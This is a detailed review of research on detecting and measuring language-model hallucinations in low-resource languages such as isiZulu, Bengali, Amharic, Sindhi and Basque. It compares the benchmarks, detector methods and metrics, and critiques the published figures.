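Multi-Hall-SA is better suited to comparing languages because it tests the same facts in each. Ralethe and Buys took their texts from the South African government's services website, which publishes parallel versions in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out facts found in both the English text and its counterpart, then changed a time, name, number or place in both. For example, the six-month limit for claiming unemployment insurance after losing a job became two years in the false version.

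The test has 3,500 statements per language, half of them true. Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters classified each statement twice, once without added facts and once with up to five related facts from a database. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over the four South African languages.

| Model | English | South African languages | English, with facts | South African languages, with facts |
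|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 63.5 | 82.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 72.3 | 54.8 | 76.8 | 64.6 |

From memory, the models scored about 13 points lower on average in the South African languages than in English. T0++ and Llama 3.1 scored below 66.7 in those languages, the F1 of a program that calls every statement a hallucination. On average, the models missed about 21% of the hallucinations they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only about 5% of the true statements they had accepted in English. Llama 3.1 also tended to accept too many hallucinations in Korean in the SWORD test.

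Ralethe and Buys report that models detect up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations in South African languages. That figure matches the relative drop in Llama 3.1's rounded F1 score, from 72 to 55, but F1 also depends on false alarms, so it isn't a count of detected hallucinations. Ralethe and Buys also report that the added facts cut the gap between languages by 59.4% on average, but in their published scores it falls from 12.6 points to 6.4, or by about half.

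The added facts halved the gap, which suggests that much of the problem was missing knowledge. Changed names were especially hard to detect. Without the added facts, Gemma's F1 for them was 84 in English and 68 in the South African languages, and the facts raised the second figure to 87. Changed numbers were easier, with scores of 89 and 83 without the facts.

The database covered about 88% of the people, places and other entities in the test, and Ralethe and Buys describe the result as an upper limit on what real retrieval could achieve. Their sample prompt also includes an English translation of the isiZulu statement. If the prompts in the experiment also included translations, part of the gain came from translation.

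Some labels are doubtful. Two fluent bilingual speakers checked 500 pairs of statements for each South African language, and both found a fault in 158 of the 2,000 pairs. The share of faulty pairs ranged from 6% in isiZulu to almost 10% in Sepedi, the language with the lowest scores, so faulty items may explain a little of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, the statement labeled as true says that the social security agency's offices in Pretoria process grant applications, and the one labeled as hallucinated places those offices in Durban. The agency serves the whole country, so the second statement is probably also true.

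Larger models may do much better. In a preliminary check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both answered every question correctly in isiZulu and Sepedi versions of two multiple-choice tests. But Ralethe and Buys didn't run either model on Multi-Hall-SA.

### False alarms and misses in Bengali

BenHalluEval adapts HaluEval's approach to Bengali. GPT-5.4 wrote 12,000 hallucinated texts for four tasks: answering questions in Bengali, answering them in a mixture of Bengali and English written in Latin letters, summarising, and solving maths problems step by step. Seven models judged these texts and the correct versions. Each model's score is the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, which equals 100% minus balanced accuracy. Lower is better, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

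| Model and task | False alarms | Misses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, Bengali questions | 85.9% | 24.9% | 55.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo, maths | 1.6% | 97.0% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1, Bengali questions | 13.8% | 78.1% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Bengali questions, reasoning first | 83.3% | 12.9% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, maths | 19.9% | 16.3% | 18.1% |

Mistral-Nemo rejected most correct answers to questions but accepted almost every faulty solution to a maths problem. Llama 3.1 accepted most false answers until the prompt told it to reason first. It then rejected most correct ones, so its average error hardly changed. A test containing only hallucinated answers would have shown a large improvement, because misses fell from 78% to 13%.

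Reasoning helped in one case, cutting Mistral-Nemo's average error on summaries from 40.2% to 29.8%, mainly by reducing false alarms. DeepSeek-R1's result shows that a fairly small model can find errors in Bengali maths.

BenHalluEval has no English version, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from Bengali. Like HaluEval, it also labels some poor answers as hallucinated although they aren't false, such as "Some" in reply to a question about the number of players in a cricket team.

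*BenHalluEval* concludes that training on Bengali matters more than model size, because TigerLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model built for Bengali, did well on questions and summaries. But TigerLLM missed 85.5% of the errors in maths. *PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), however, found no significant difference in hallucination between models trained specifically for Persian and other models.

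More data for South Asian languages is becoming available. *BHRAM-IL*, by Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, compiles 36,047 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (2026) describes a contest entry for Bengali detection that borrows part of its method from BenHalluEval.

### When the detector can see the correct text

Halluverse-M3 does not require detectors to know the facts. Abdaljalil and colleagues started with conversation summaries and answers to questions, all in English, translated them with Google Translate, and had native speakers discard bad translations. A language model then introduced one error into each text. Two native speakers per language checked the results.

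The detector sees the correct text beside the altered text and classifies the error as a wrong name, a wrong relationship (such as the order of events), or an invented statement. Guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o did best, but it had also introduced the errors, which may have given it an advantage.

| | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 88.6% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
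| GPT-4o, summaries | 80.2% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Mistral 7B, answers | 65.5% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 56.7% |
| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o scored 7 to 9 points lower in Hindi than in English even when it was given the correct text, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. The model may be worse at reading Hindi. But people's agreement fell across languages in the same order as the models' accuracy, so the types of error may also have been harder to tell apart in the translated texts.

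Generating errors automatically was harder in some languages. Abdaljalil and colleagues had to discard many of the altered relationships in Hindi and Turkish because they were ungrammatical.

### Three ways to detect a guess

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in a model. In one example, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County when asked in English or German, but named Harbor Beach when asked in Bengali. A detector might catch the wrong answer without access to the correct one if the model's confidence in it was lower.

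The most direct method is to train a classifier on the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it produces an answer. Datta and colleagues recorded numbers from the last layer as the model produced the first token of its answer, then trained a small neural network on labelled examples to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones. One version used the output of the layer's self-attention, which combines information from different words. The other used activations from its fully connected part, which processes the result.

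SelfCheckGPT needs only the model's answers. The model first gives its most likely answer, then 20 more with some randomness. Datta and colleagues used a version that estimates how probable each word of the main answer is, judging by the words in the other 20:

score = 1 − e^(−L)

L is the average of −log p over the words of the main answer, where p is each word's estimated probability. Suppose the main answer is a single word. If 18 of the 20 other answers give the same word, p is about 0.9 and L is about 0.1. If only two do, p is about 0.1 and L is about 2.3, so the answer is much more suspect.

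Semantic entropy compares meanings instead of words. A second model groups the 20 answers by meaning, and the detector calculates how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

P(group) is the combined probability of the answers in a group. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, it is about 0.69, and if 20 equally likely answers all differ in meaning, it is about 3.0. The method can group different wordings of the same answer together, but only if the grouping model works in the language.

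SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need no labelled examples, but they can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

### Accuracy fell further than detection

Datta and colleagues built a question set called mTREx by using GPT-4o-mini to translate facts derived from Wikipedia into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The questions ask for a place's capital, country or official language, with about 2,500 of each type per language. Four models answered them: Mistral 7B and 24B, and Llama 8B and 70B. The table shows the averages for capitals. The classifier is the version that reads fully connected activations, trained separately in each language.

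| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Classifier, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Model accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali and 66% lower in Urdu than in English, while the classifier's AUROC was only 6% and 11% lower. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors lose much less performance than the models they monitor.

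Comparing percentages this way makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because accuracy on these questions can fall almost to zero, while a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. If we count only the part of the AUROC above 0.5, the classifier lost 17% in Bengali and 31% in Urdu, still far less than the models lost in accuracy. Semantic entropy lost 48% and 57%, only slightly less than the models did.

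The paper's own measure, TPHR, has a similar weakness. It divides the size of the change in accuracy by the size of the change in AUROC, both relative to English, then takes the base-10 logarithm. A value of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. For Mistral 24B on Bengali capitals, accuracy changed by 51 points and AUROC rose by 1 point, giving 1.71. Such values depend heavily on tiny changes in AUROC and don't show whether AUROC rose or fell.

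Datta and colleagues also used multiple-choice exam questions from Global MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The next table compares English with Bengali on all five sets of questions. The last two columns show how much above-chance performance was lost, treating chance as 0% for the mTREx questions.

| Questions | Correct, English | Correct, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali | Accuracy lost | AUROC lost |
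|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 64% | 17% |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 64% | 6% |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 62% | 3% |
| Science and maths exams | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 53% | 47% |
| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 59% | 59% |

On the exam questions, the classifier's performance dropped about as much as the models' did. Its robustness was therefore shown only for short factual questions and may not extend to other tasks. Datta and colleagues didn't test longer answers, which can contain several errors at once.

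They suggest that detection holds up because it is a choice between two options, while answering means picking the right token from a large vocabulary. But the classifier also chose between two options on the exam questions, where it did much worse. Their further evidence is that the classifier's outputs were about as decisive in Urdu as in English, but this doesn't explain its accuracy, because a classifier can be decisive and wrong.

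Alternatively, the classifier may have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong. All the questions in an mTREx set ask for the same kind of fact, and Datta and colleagues split them at random between training and testing. If a model's few correct answers in Bengali were mostly about places in one country, a classifier could do well by recognising those places. The exam questions are more varied, which would make such a shortcut harder to find.

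Some scores also depend on very few correct answers. Mistral 7B answered 5% of the country questions correctly in Bengali, so a test set of 500 questions would contain about 25 correct answers. When Datta and colleagues repeated the split 20 times, the AUROC for this case had a standard error of 0.054, compared with 0.014 in English.

### Correct answers with the wrong spelling

Datta and colleagues labeled an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, letter for letter, and hallucinated if it didn't. This rule works less well for translated names, which often have several accepted spellings. When Llama 70B, answering in Bengali, gave Kingstown as a capital, the rule labeled the answer hallucinated because the reference spelled the name slightly differently.

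People checked 50 of Llama 70B's answers for each language and type of question. For questions about capitals, the rule correctly judged 90% of the English answers, but only 82% of the Bengali answers and 80% of the German, Hindi and Urdu ones. Outside English, it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers.

The models' accuracy in Bengali is therefore probably higher than reported. Llama 70B got 37% of the capitals right by this rule. If all the mistakes in the check were wrongly rejected answers, the true figure would be about 55%, and the gap with its 86% in English would shrink from 49 points to 31. Faulty questions may account for some of the remaining gap, since about one in ten of the translations the researchers checked had an error, usually in how a name was written.

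The effect on the detectors' scores is harder to predict. Random mistakes in the labels would lower the AUROC, so the detectors might be better than they look. But a classifier trained on these labels could also learn to recognise names with several spellings. It would then score higher by predicting the labelling rule's mistakes.

### A classifier needs labels in each language

Datta and colleagues also trained classifiers on English answers alone and on answers in all five languages together. The table shows the average AUROC on capitals for the classifiers that use the output of self-attention.

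| Training data | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language of the test | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

A classifier trained only on English was close to useless in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For Mistral 7B in Urdu, its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Adding the other languages to the training data recovered almost all of the loss.

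Datta and colleagues explain this with a simplified example. Suppose one of the model's internal numbers is usually near −5 for hallucinated answers and +5 for correct ones in English, but near +10 for hallucinated answers and −10 for correct ones in Urdu. The two groups are easy to separate within each language, but a rule based on the English values would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

Exam questions were an exception. On science and maths questions in Bengali, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.62 when trained on English and 0.64 when trained on Bengali. This is probably because the prompt asked every model to begin its answer with A, B, C or D, whatever the language. The classifier reads the model's state at that first token, and this state may be similar in Bengali and English when the token is the same letter. A capital city's name in Bengali script, by contrast, begins with a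 very different token from its English name.

The classifiers for capitals and countries used about 2,000 labelled answers per language, and each subject model needed its own classifier. Datta and colleagues write that modest training data in the language is enough, but they didn't test smaller amounts. A program could label these answers by comparing each one with a translated name. A long answer in Bengali has no such reference, so people would have to label it.

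### French, Bengali and Amharic

In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) built a more elaborate classifier and tested it in a language with even fewer resources. MultiHaluDet gives a language model a question with an answer and records statistics about the model's internal states from its early layers to its last. Several classifiers then combine these statistics into one score.

Alvi and colleagues used HaluEval and a set of questions from TriviaQA, an English quiz dataset. They translated both into French, Bengali and Amharic with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the program's AUROC when it reads Mistral 7B's states.

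| | English | French | Bengali | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, MultiHaluDet | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.785 |
| HaluEval, best earlier method | 0.954 | 0.921 | 0.784 | 0.623 |
| TriviaQA, MultiHaluDet | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.758 |
| TriviaQA, best earlier method | 0.851 | 0.813 | 0.692 | 0.541 |

MultiHaluDet beat the earlier methods in every language tested, and its lead was largest in Amharic. But its AUROC was about 0.2 lower in Amharic than in English, a loss of roughly 40% of its performance above chance on HaluEval. Alvi and colleagues attribute the drop to the underlying models' limited ability in Amharic.

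The English score is less impressive than it looks, because HaluEval's false answers are usually much longer than its right ones, and a detector can use length as a shortcut. Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Most false answers will still be longer after translation, so a detector that relied only on length should have lost much less in Amharic. The TriviaQA set may contain a similar shortcut, because it pairs reference answers with wrong answers written by a small Gemma model, and the two probably differ in style.

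Alvi and colleagues say their method works without fine-tuning in each language. This is true of the language model, which they left unchanged, but they don't make clear whether they trained the classifier on translated examples. If they used only English examples, the Bengali result is far better than Datta and colleagues' experiments would suggest. If they trained it in each language, both sets of results indicate that such classifiers can work in Bengali when trained with labeled Bengali examples.

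The team also checked the Amharic translations less thoroughly, though they needed it most. Three of the researchers speak Bengali, but the team checked the French and Amharic translations by translating samples back into English and comparing the meaning. An unnatural Amharic sentence could easily pass that test.

### Why the results differ

Without reference text, a judge model must understand a statement and have learned the facts needed to check it. A small open model may fail at both for a Sepedi statement about unemployment insurance. Supplying facts closed about half of the gap in Multi-Hall-SA. A gap of several points remained in Halluverse-M3, where models were given the correct text and the task was mostly reading.

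A classifier on internal states detects how the model's state differs when the model is guessing, so it can work without facts such as the capital of Irion County. That difference can persist in a language the model handles poorly. This advantage applies mainly when the classifier monitors the model that wrote the answer. In MultiHaluDet's tests, the answers didn't come from the monitored model, so the classifier's task was closer to a judge's. That may be one reason its performance dropped more in Amharic. Another may be that Amharic has fewer resources than any language Datta and colleagues tested.

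The metrics differ too. Multi-Hall-SA reports F1 for a model's yes-or-no verdicts, so a model that labels fewer statements as hallucinations in isiZulu gets a lower F1 even if it still rates false statements as more likely to be hallucinations than true ones. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC. If Ralethe and Buys had calculated AUROC from how likely each model was to answer "hallucination", the gap might have been smaller. A user would still need labelled examples in isiZulu to choose a suitable threshold.

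The choice of detector depends on which labels, model access and sources are available. Classifiers need labels and access to the model's internal states, and users of most commercial models can't see those states. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need neither, but they averaged an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56 on the Bengali exam questions, barely above chance. A judge model with good retrieval needs no labels to run, but it needs a source that contains the facts.

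Even a detector that works equally well in two languages can give users very different results. Suppose a detector correctly judges 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones in both English and Bengali, and the models answer as accurately as they did on capitals.

| Per 100 answers | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77 | 28 |
| Correct answers that the detector passes | 54 | 20 |
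| Wrong answers that the detector passes | 7 | 22 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 11% | 52% |

A user who trusted only the answers that passed would be misled about one time in nine in English but about half the time in Bengali, because the model gave many more wrong answers in Bengali to begin with.

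## Whether models hallucinate more in low-resource languages

Most studies find that models get more facts wrong in low-resource languages, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. Datta and colleagues found that models answered far fewer questions about capitals correctly in Bengali than in English, yet Multi-FAct gave Swahili biographies about the same score as English ones. In one of the broadest studies so far, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no relationship between a language's resources and the share of text that models hallucinate in it.

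### A corrected estimate for 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated how much models hallucinate in long answers to factual questions. They ran a detector on the answers and corrected the results for the detector's measured mistakes.

The detector, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, takes a Wikipedia text and an answer and labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. One detector trained on the machine-translated examples from all 30 languages worked better than 30 detectors each trained on one language. In Arabic, for example, its F1 against human labels was 61.6, compared with 54.4 for the detector trained only on Arabic.

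To measure the detector's mistakes, the researchers compared its flags with mFAVA's labels, which are gold in five languages and only silver in the other 25. Eleven open models then answered the study's 51,133 questions, and the detector flagged suspect tokens in their answers. The estimated hallucination rate for each language is:

HR = 100 × P × H / (R × N)

- HR is the estimated percentage of tokens that are hallucinated.
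- H is the number of tokens that the detector flagged.
- P is the detector's precision in that language, the share of its flags that are correct.
- R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags.
- N is the total number of tokens in the answers.

Suppose the detector flags 10,000 of 100,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8. About 6,000 of the flags are correct. Those are 80% of the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 6,000 / 0.8, or 7,500, and the estimated hallucination rate is 7.5%.

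The models' average hallucination rates ranged from about 7% to 12%. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate of any language, 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.81%. The rates did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles in a language or with its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better. Those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the proportion of hallucinated tokens was no higher.

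Models that officially support more languages had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88. The Gemma 2 models, which officially support only English, had the lowest rates. This is weak evidence that adding languages causes hallucination, because the correlation appears to be based on only five data points, judging by its published p-value of 0.049, and the model families also differ in their training data and methods.

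### What the correction depends on

The formula multiplies the share of flagged tokens by P / R, so errors in measuring precision or recall directly affect the estimate. The table shows P / R for four languages.

| Language and labels | Precision | Recall | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sindhi, silver | 82.0% | 69.4% | 1.18 |
| Hebrew, silver | 82.8% | 33.0% | 2.51 |
| German, silver | 91.6% | 87.8% | 1.04 |
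| German, gold | 58.2% | 74.1% | 0.79 |
| Turkish, silver | 89.6% | 83.9% | 1.07 |
| Turkish, gold | 79.7% | 67.0% | 1.19 |

Dividing the published rates by these multipliers shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi tokens. Most of the 11-point gap between the two languages therefore comes from the correction. Hebrew's multiplier is large because the detector found only a third of the errors that GPT-4 inserted in Hebrew. If the detector is better at finding errors that models make naturally, the Hebrew estimate is too high.

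Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend the silver labels by reporting a correlation of 0.83 between estimates based on silver and gold labels, for three models in five languages. But both estimates start from the same flagged tokens and differ only in the multiplier, so they would probably correlate even if the silver labels were poor. The choice of labels can also change a comparison between languages. With silver labels, one German estimate was 11.5% and one Turkish estimate was 11.8%. With gold labels, they were 8.7% and 13.2%.

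Even the gold labels weren't fully independent of GPT-4. Annotators could join only if they reached 40% agreement with its labels in a short trial. When all five annotators had labelled the same 50 texts, the researchers kept the labels of the one who agreed with GPT-4 most.

The formula also relies on precision measured on a test set, but precision depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flags 80% of hallucinated tokens and 5% of correct ones has a precision of about 87% on a test set where 30% of tokens are hallucinated. In ordinary answers where only 5% are hallucinated, it flags 8.75% of all tokens, and fewer than half of those flags are correct. Using the test set's 87%, the formula estimates that 9.5% of tokens are hallucinated, nearly twice the true rate.

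The same problem can make differences between languages look smaller. If the true hallucination rate in another language were 10%, twice the rate in the first language, the formula would give 13.6%, which is only 43% higher than the first language's estimate.

mFAVA probably has this problem to some degree, since GPT-4 deliberately added six kinds of error to its short test answers. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, avoids it by using the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct tokens that the detector flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

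true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the first language above, that is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%. This method still assumes that the detector's recall and false-alarm rate are the same on test data and real answers. It also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-alarm rate. With a recall of 33%, as in Hebrew, any error in the flagged share is at least tripled in the estimate.

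### The languages and subjects left out

The five languages with gold labels are all high-resource, and the other 25 don't include English, Bengali or any language of sub-Saharan Africa. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wanted to cover more language families but found that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote poorly in languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil. Leaving these out was reasonable, since GPT-4 had to write the test data. But models that write a language badly may also hallucinate more in it, so the study may have excluded the languages in which models hallucinate most.

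The choice of articles may also have made the languages look more alike. Each question came from a Wikipedia article that had at least 2,000 characters and had been edited by several people, and the researchers skipped articles marked as unfinished or unverified. They aimed for about 1,000 articles per language but ended up with 519 in Sindhi and 186 in Hindi. These filters make the reference texts more reliable, but they also favour well-documented subjects, which models probably know more about.

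The eleven models came from six families and had at most 9 billion parameters. On average, the larger ones hallucinated less, and the difference between small and large models was greater in families that support many languages. The results may not apply to today's much larger models.

### When the answer is in the passage

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found a clear gap between languages. They gave five models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appeared in it word for word. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, has training data in 215 languages, but they tested the models only in English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

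Each language had its own detector, a small model trained on correct answers and on false answers that GPT-5-mini had written. The table shows how much the detectors flagged for three of the five models.

| Model and measure | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, tokens | 3% | 9% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, answers | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B, tokens | 1% | 3% | 8% | 17% |
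| Qwen3 14B, answers | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito 70B, tokens | 2% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Cogito 70B, answers | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model had its lowest measured hallucination rate in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic. The models were given an article containing the answer, so missing knowledge can't easily explain the pattern. Either the models were worse at reading and writing Icelandic, or the Icelandic detector raised more false alarms.

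The published results can't show whether models hallucinate more in low-resource languages. Thoresen and Smart report that the detectors correctly labelled about 90% of tokens in Danish and German, but they give no accuracy for Icelandic or English. They didn't correct the hallucination rates for detector errors, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages. If the Icelandic detector had a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower Cogito's rate of hallucinated tokens in Icelandic from 15% to about 6%, close to its uncorrected German rate.

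### When models answer from memory

Studies of Indian languages ask models to answer without a source. In *Better To Ask in English?*, Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) asked models the same 200 questions, mostly about India, in English and 19 Indian languages. A large Llama model scored each answer for factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o correctly named Balshastri Jambhekar as the editor of the first Marathi newspaper when asked in English, but invented a different editor when asked in Marathi. Gemma 2 9B averaged 3.69 in English, 3.45 in Hindi, 2.69 in Bengali and 2.12 in Sindhi.

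Rohera and colleagues conclude that models consistently did better in English than in every Indian language, but GPT-4o scored higher in Hindi (4.32) than in English (4.24). The scores also did not simply rise with the amount of text in each language. Gemma scored 3.57 in Sanskrit and 3.50 in Dogri, both well above its score in Bengali, which has far more digital text. No person checked the judge's scores, so it may have been too harsh in some languages and too lenient in others. The three models that answered in both Odia and Urdu have identical results in the two languages on all six measures, which suggests a copying error.

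Jain, Mahajan and colleagues published a larger successor, *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, in August 2026. It used 3,471 questions about India, based mainly on textbooks and exam guides. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two models of similar size, one of them built for Indian languages.

| Model | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
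| Sarvam 30B, built for Indian languages | 48.7% | 38.6% | 40.7% | 35.0% |

Gemma did better in Hindi than in English, while Sarvam did about 10 points worse in Hindi despite being trained on Indian languages. The gap therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

Jain and colleagues also published results for six other Indian languages, but Gemma's scores in those languages are hard to trust. For example, they report that it correctly answered 70.1% of 153 commerce questions in Assamese, which is impossible because 107 correct answers would be 69.9% and 108 would be 70.6%. Some answers may be missing from the totals.

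These scores also don't measure hallucination directly. The prompt instructed models to leave an answer blank if they didn't know it, and a blank answer isn't a hallucination. The judge rejected any answer in the wrong language, even if it was true.

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence because people judged the answers. Professional translators put TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. People then labelled each model's answers to the same 100 questions in every language. The table shows the percentage they judged truthful.

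| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 73% | 73% | 71% | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 70% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 61% | 63% | 51% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B, base version | 36% | 58% | 58% | 60% | 54% |

The first three models, all trained to follow instructions, did worst in Basque. The gap between English and Basque was 11 points for Gemma and 33 for the small Llama model. With 100 questions, chance could explain part of the 11-point gap, but the 33-point gap is too large for that.

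TruthfulQA counts replies such as "I have no comment" as truthful, so the base version of Llama misleadingly seems least truthful in English. People judged 98% of the model's English answers informative, but only 67% to 72% of its Spanish, Catalan and Galician ones.

The test format also affected the result. On multiple-choice questions, six instruction-trained models averaged 57.7% in English and 58.2% in Galician. When the same models wrote their own answers and a judge model scored them, the averages were 76.5% in English and 67.1% in Galician, a gap of about 9 points that did not appear on the multiple-choice test. The human labels fit the judge's results better than they fit the multiple-choice results.

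Models can hallucinate more on TruthfulQA in Arabic than in English, even though Arabic has plentiful data. In *AraHalluEval* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a hallucination rate of 64.9% in Arabic and 54.8% in English. DeepSeek-R1's rates were closer, at 51.9% and 48.2%. Any answer that didn't match the reference counted as a hallucination, so these rates may include some harmless differences from the reference.

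*CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports a much larger gap, with 85% of answers in English free of hallucinations, compared with 24% in low-resource languages. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) reports more hallucination in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin. That result is less convincing because it relies partly on word overlap with a reference reply.

### Checking errors in Armenian and Burmese

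*So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) tested models on 99 Burmese questions about mpox and 50 general questions in Armenian. An entailment model compared each answer with a reference answer, and an answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference.

SeaLLM, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, did best on the Burmese questions by this measure. When given no examples, it had a hallucination rate of about 5%, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5. But 40% to 50% of its answers were very generic. When asked for the symptoms of mpox, it mentioned fever and skin problems, then advised people to look after their health. Vague answers rarely contradict anything, so they lowered the rate without giving users much information.

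In Armenian, human reviewers checked the entailment model's verdicts on 50 answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave with a supporting passage. The entailment model had flagged 13 answers, but the reviewers judged nine of those correct and found nine false answers that it hadn't flagged. It classified one correct answer as a contradiction because the wording differed from the reference, yet it accepted "weightlifting" when the reference was "wrestling".

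Without the passage, the entailment model put Llama's hallucination rate at 32%. People found 20 false answers among the answers it hadn't flagged, so the true rate was at least 40%. These results show how unreliable automatic checks can be in Armenian. But Trivedi and colleagues didn't ask the same questions in English or another high-resource language, so we can't tell from their results whether the models hallucinated more because of the language.

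### Why the estimates disagree

The table compares results from five of these tests. The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because each test counts something different.

| Test | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| mFAVA | Hallucinated tokens, average of 11 models | Hebrew 16.8%, Sindhi 5.8% |
| MultiWikiQHalluA | Answers with a flagged token, Cogito 70B | English 3%, Icelandic 19% |
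| IndicQuest | Accuracy out of 5, Gemma 2 9B | English 3.69, Sindhi 2.12 |
| IndicQuest v2 | Correct answers, Gemma 4 31B | English 62.2%, Hindi 66.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, Gemma 2 27B | English 73%, Basque 62% |

Sindhi had the lowest hallucination rate in mFAVA but one of the lowest accuracy scores in IndicQuest. Both tests included Gemma 2 models, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the questions differed, with mFAVA's drawn from Sindhi Wikipedia articles and IndicQuest's translated from English questions about India. A vague answer would also score poorly on accuracy without adding many hallucinated tokens.

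The models may not have answered mFAVA's Sindhi questions in Sindhi. In IndicQuest, the smallest Gemma model scored 5.00 in English but 2.37 in Sindhi on a 5-point scale for replying in the right language. If the mFAVA models often answered in English or Urdu, the Sindhi hallucination rate would partly measure hallucination in those languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read 60 answers to check their quality, but all were in German or Arabic.

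Answer length matters most when researchers count whole answers. If each fact in an answer has the same independent chance q of being false, the chance that an answer with n facts contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An English answer with 20 facts and a 5% error rate per fact has a 64% chance of containing an error. An Icelandic answer with five facts and a 10% error rate has a 41% chance. The model makes twice as many errors per fact in Icelandic, but English looks worse when measured by the share of answers that contain an error.

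Counting tokens causes a different problem, because models often split words from low-resource languages into more pieces. Thoresen and Smart suggest that this raises the share of tokens that are hallucinated. The share wouldn't change if every word split into the same number of pieces, but unfamiliar names may split into more pieces than common words. Suppose a 20-word answer contains a wrong two-word name. If the name becomes six tokens and the other 18 words become 27, then 18% of the tokens are hallucinated, although only 10% of the words are wrong.

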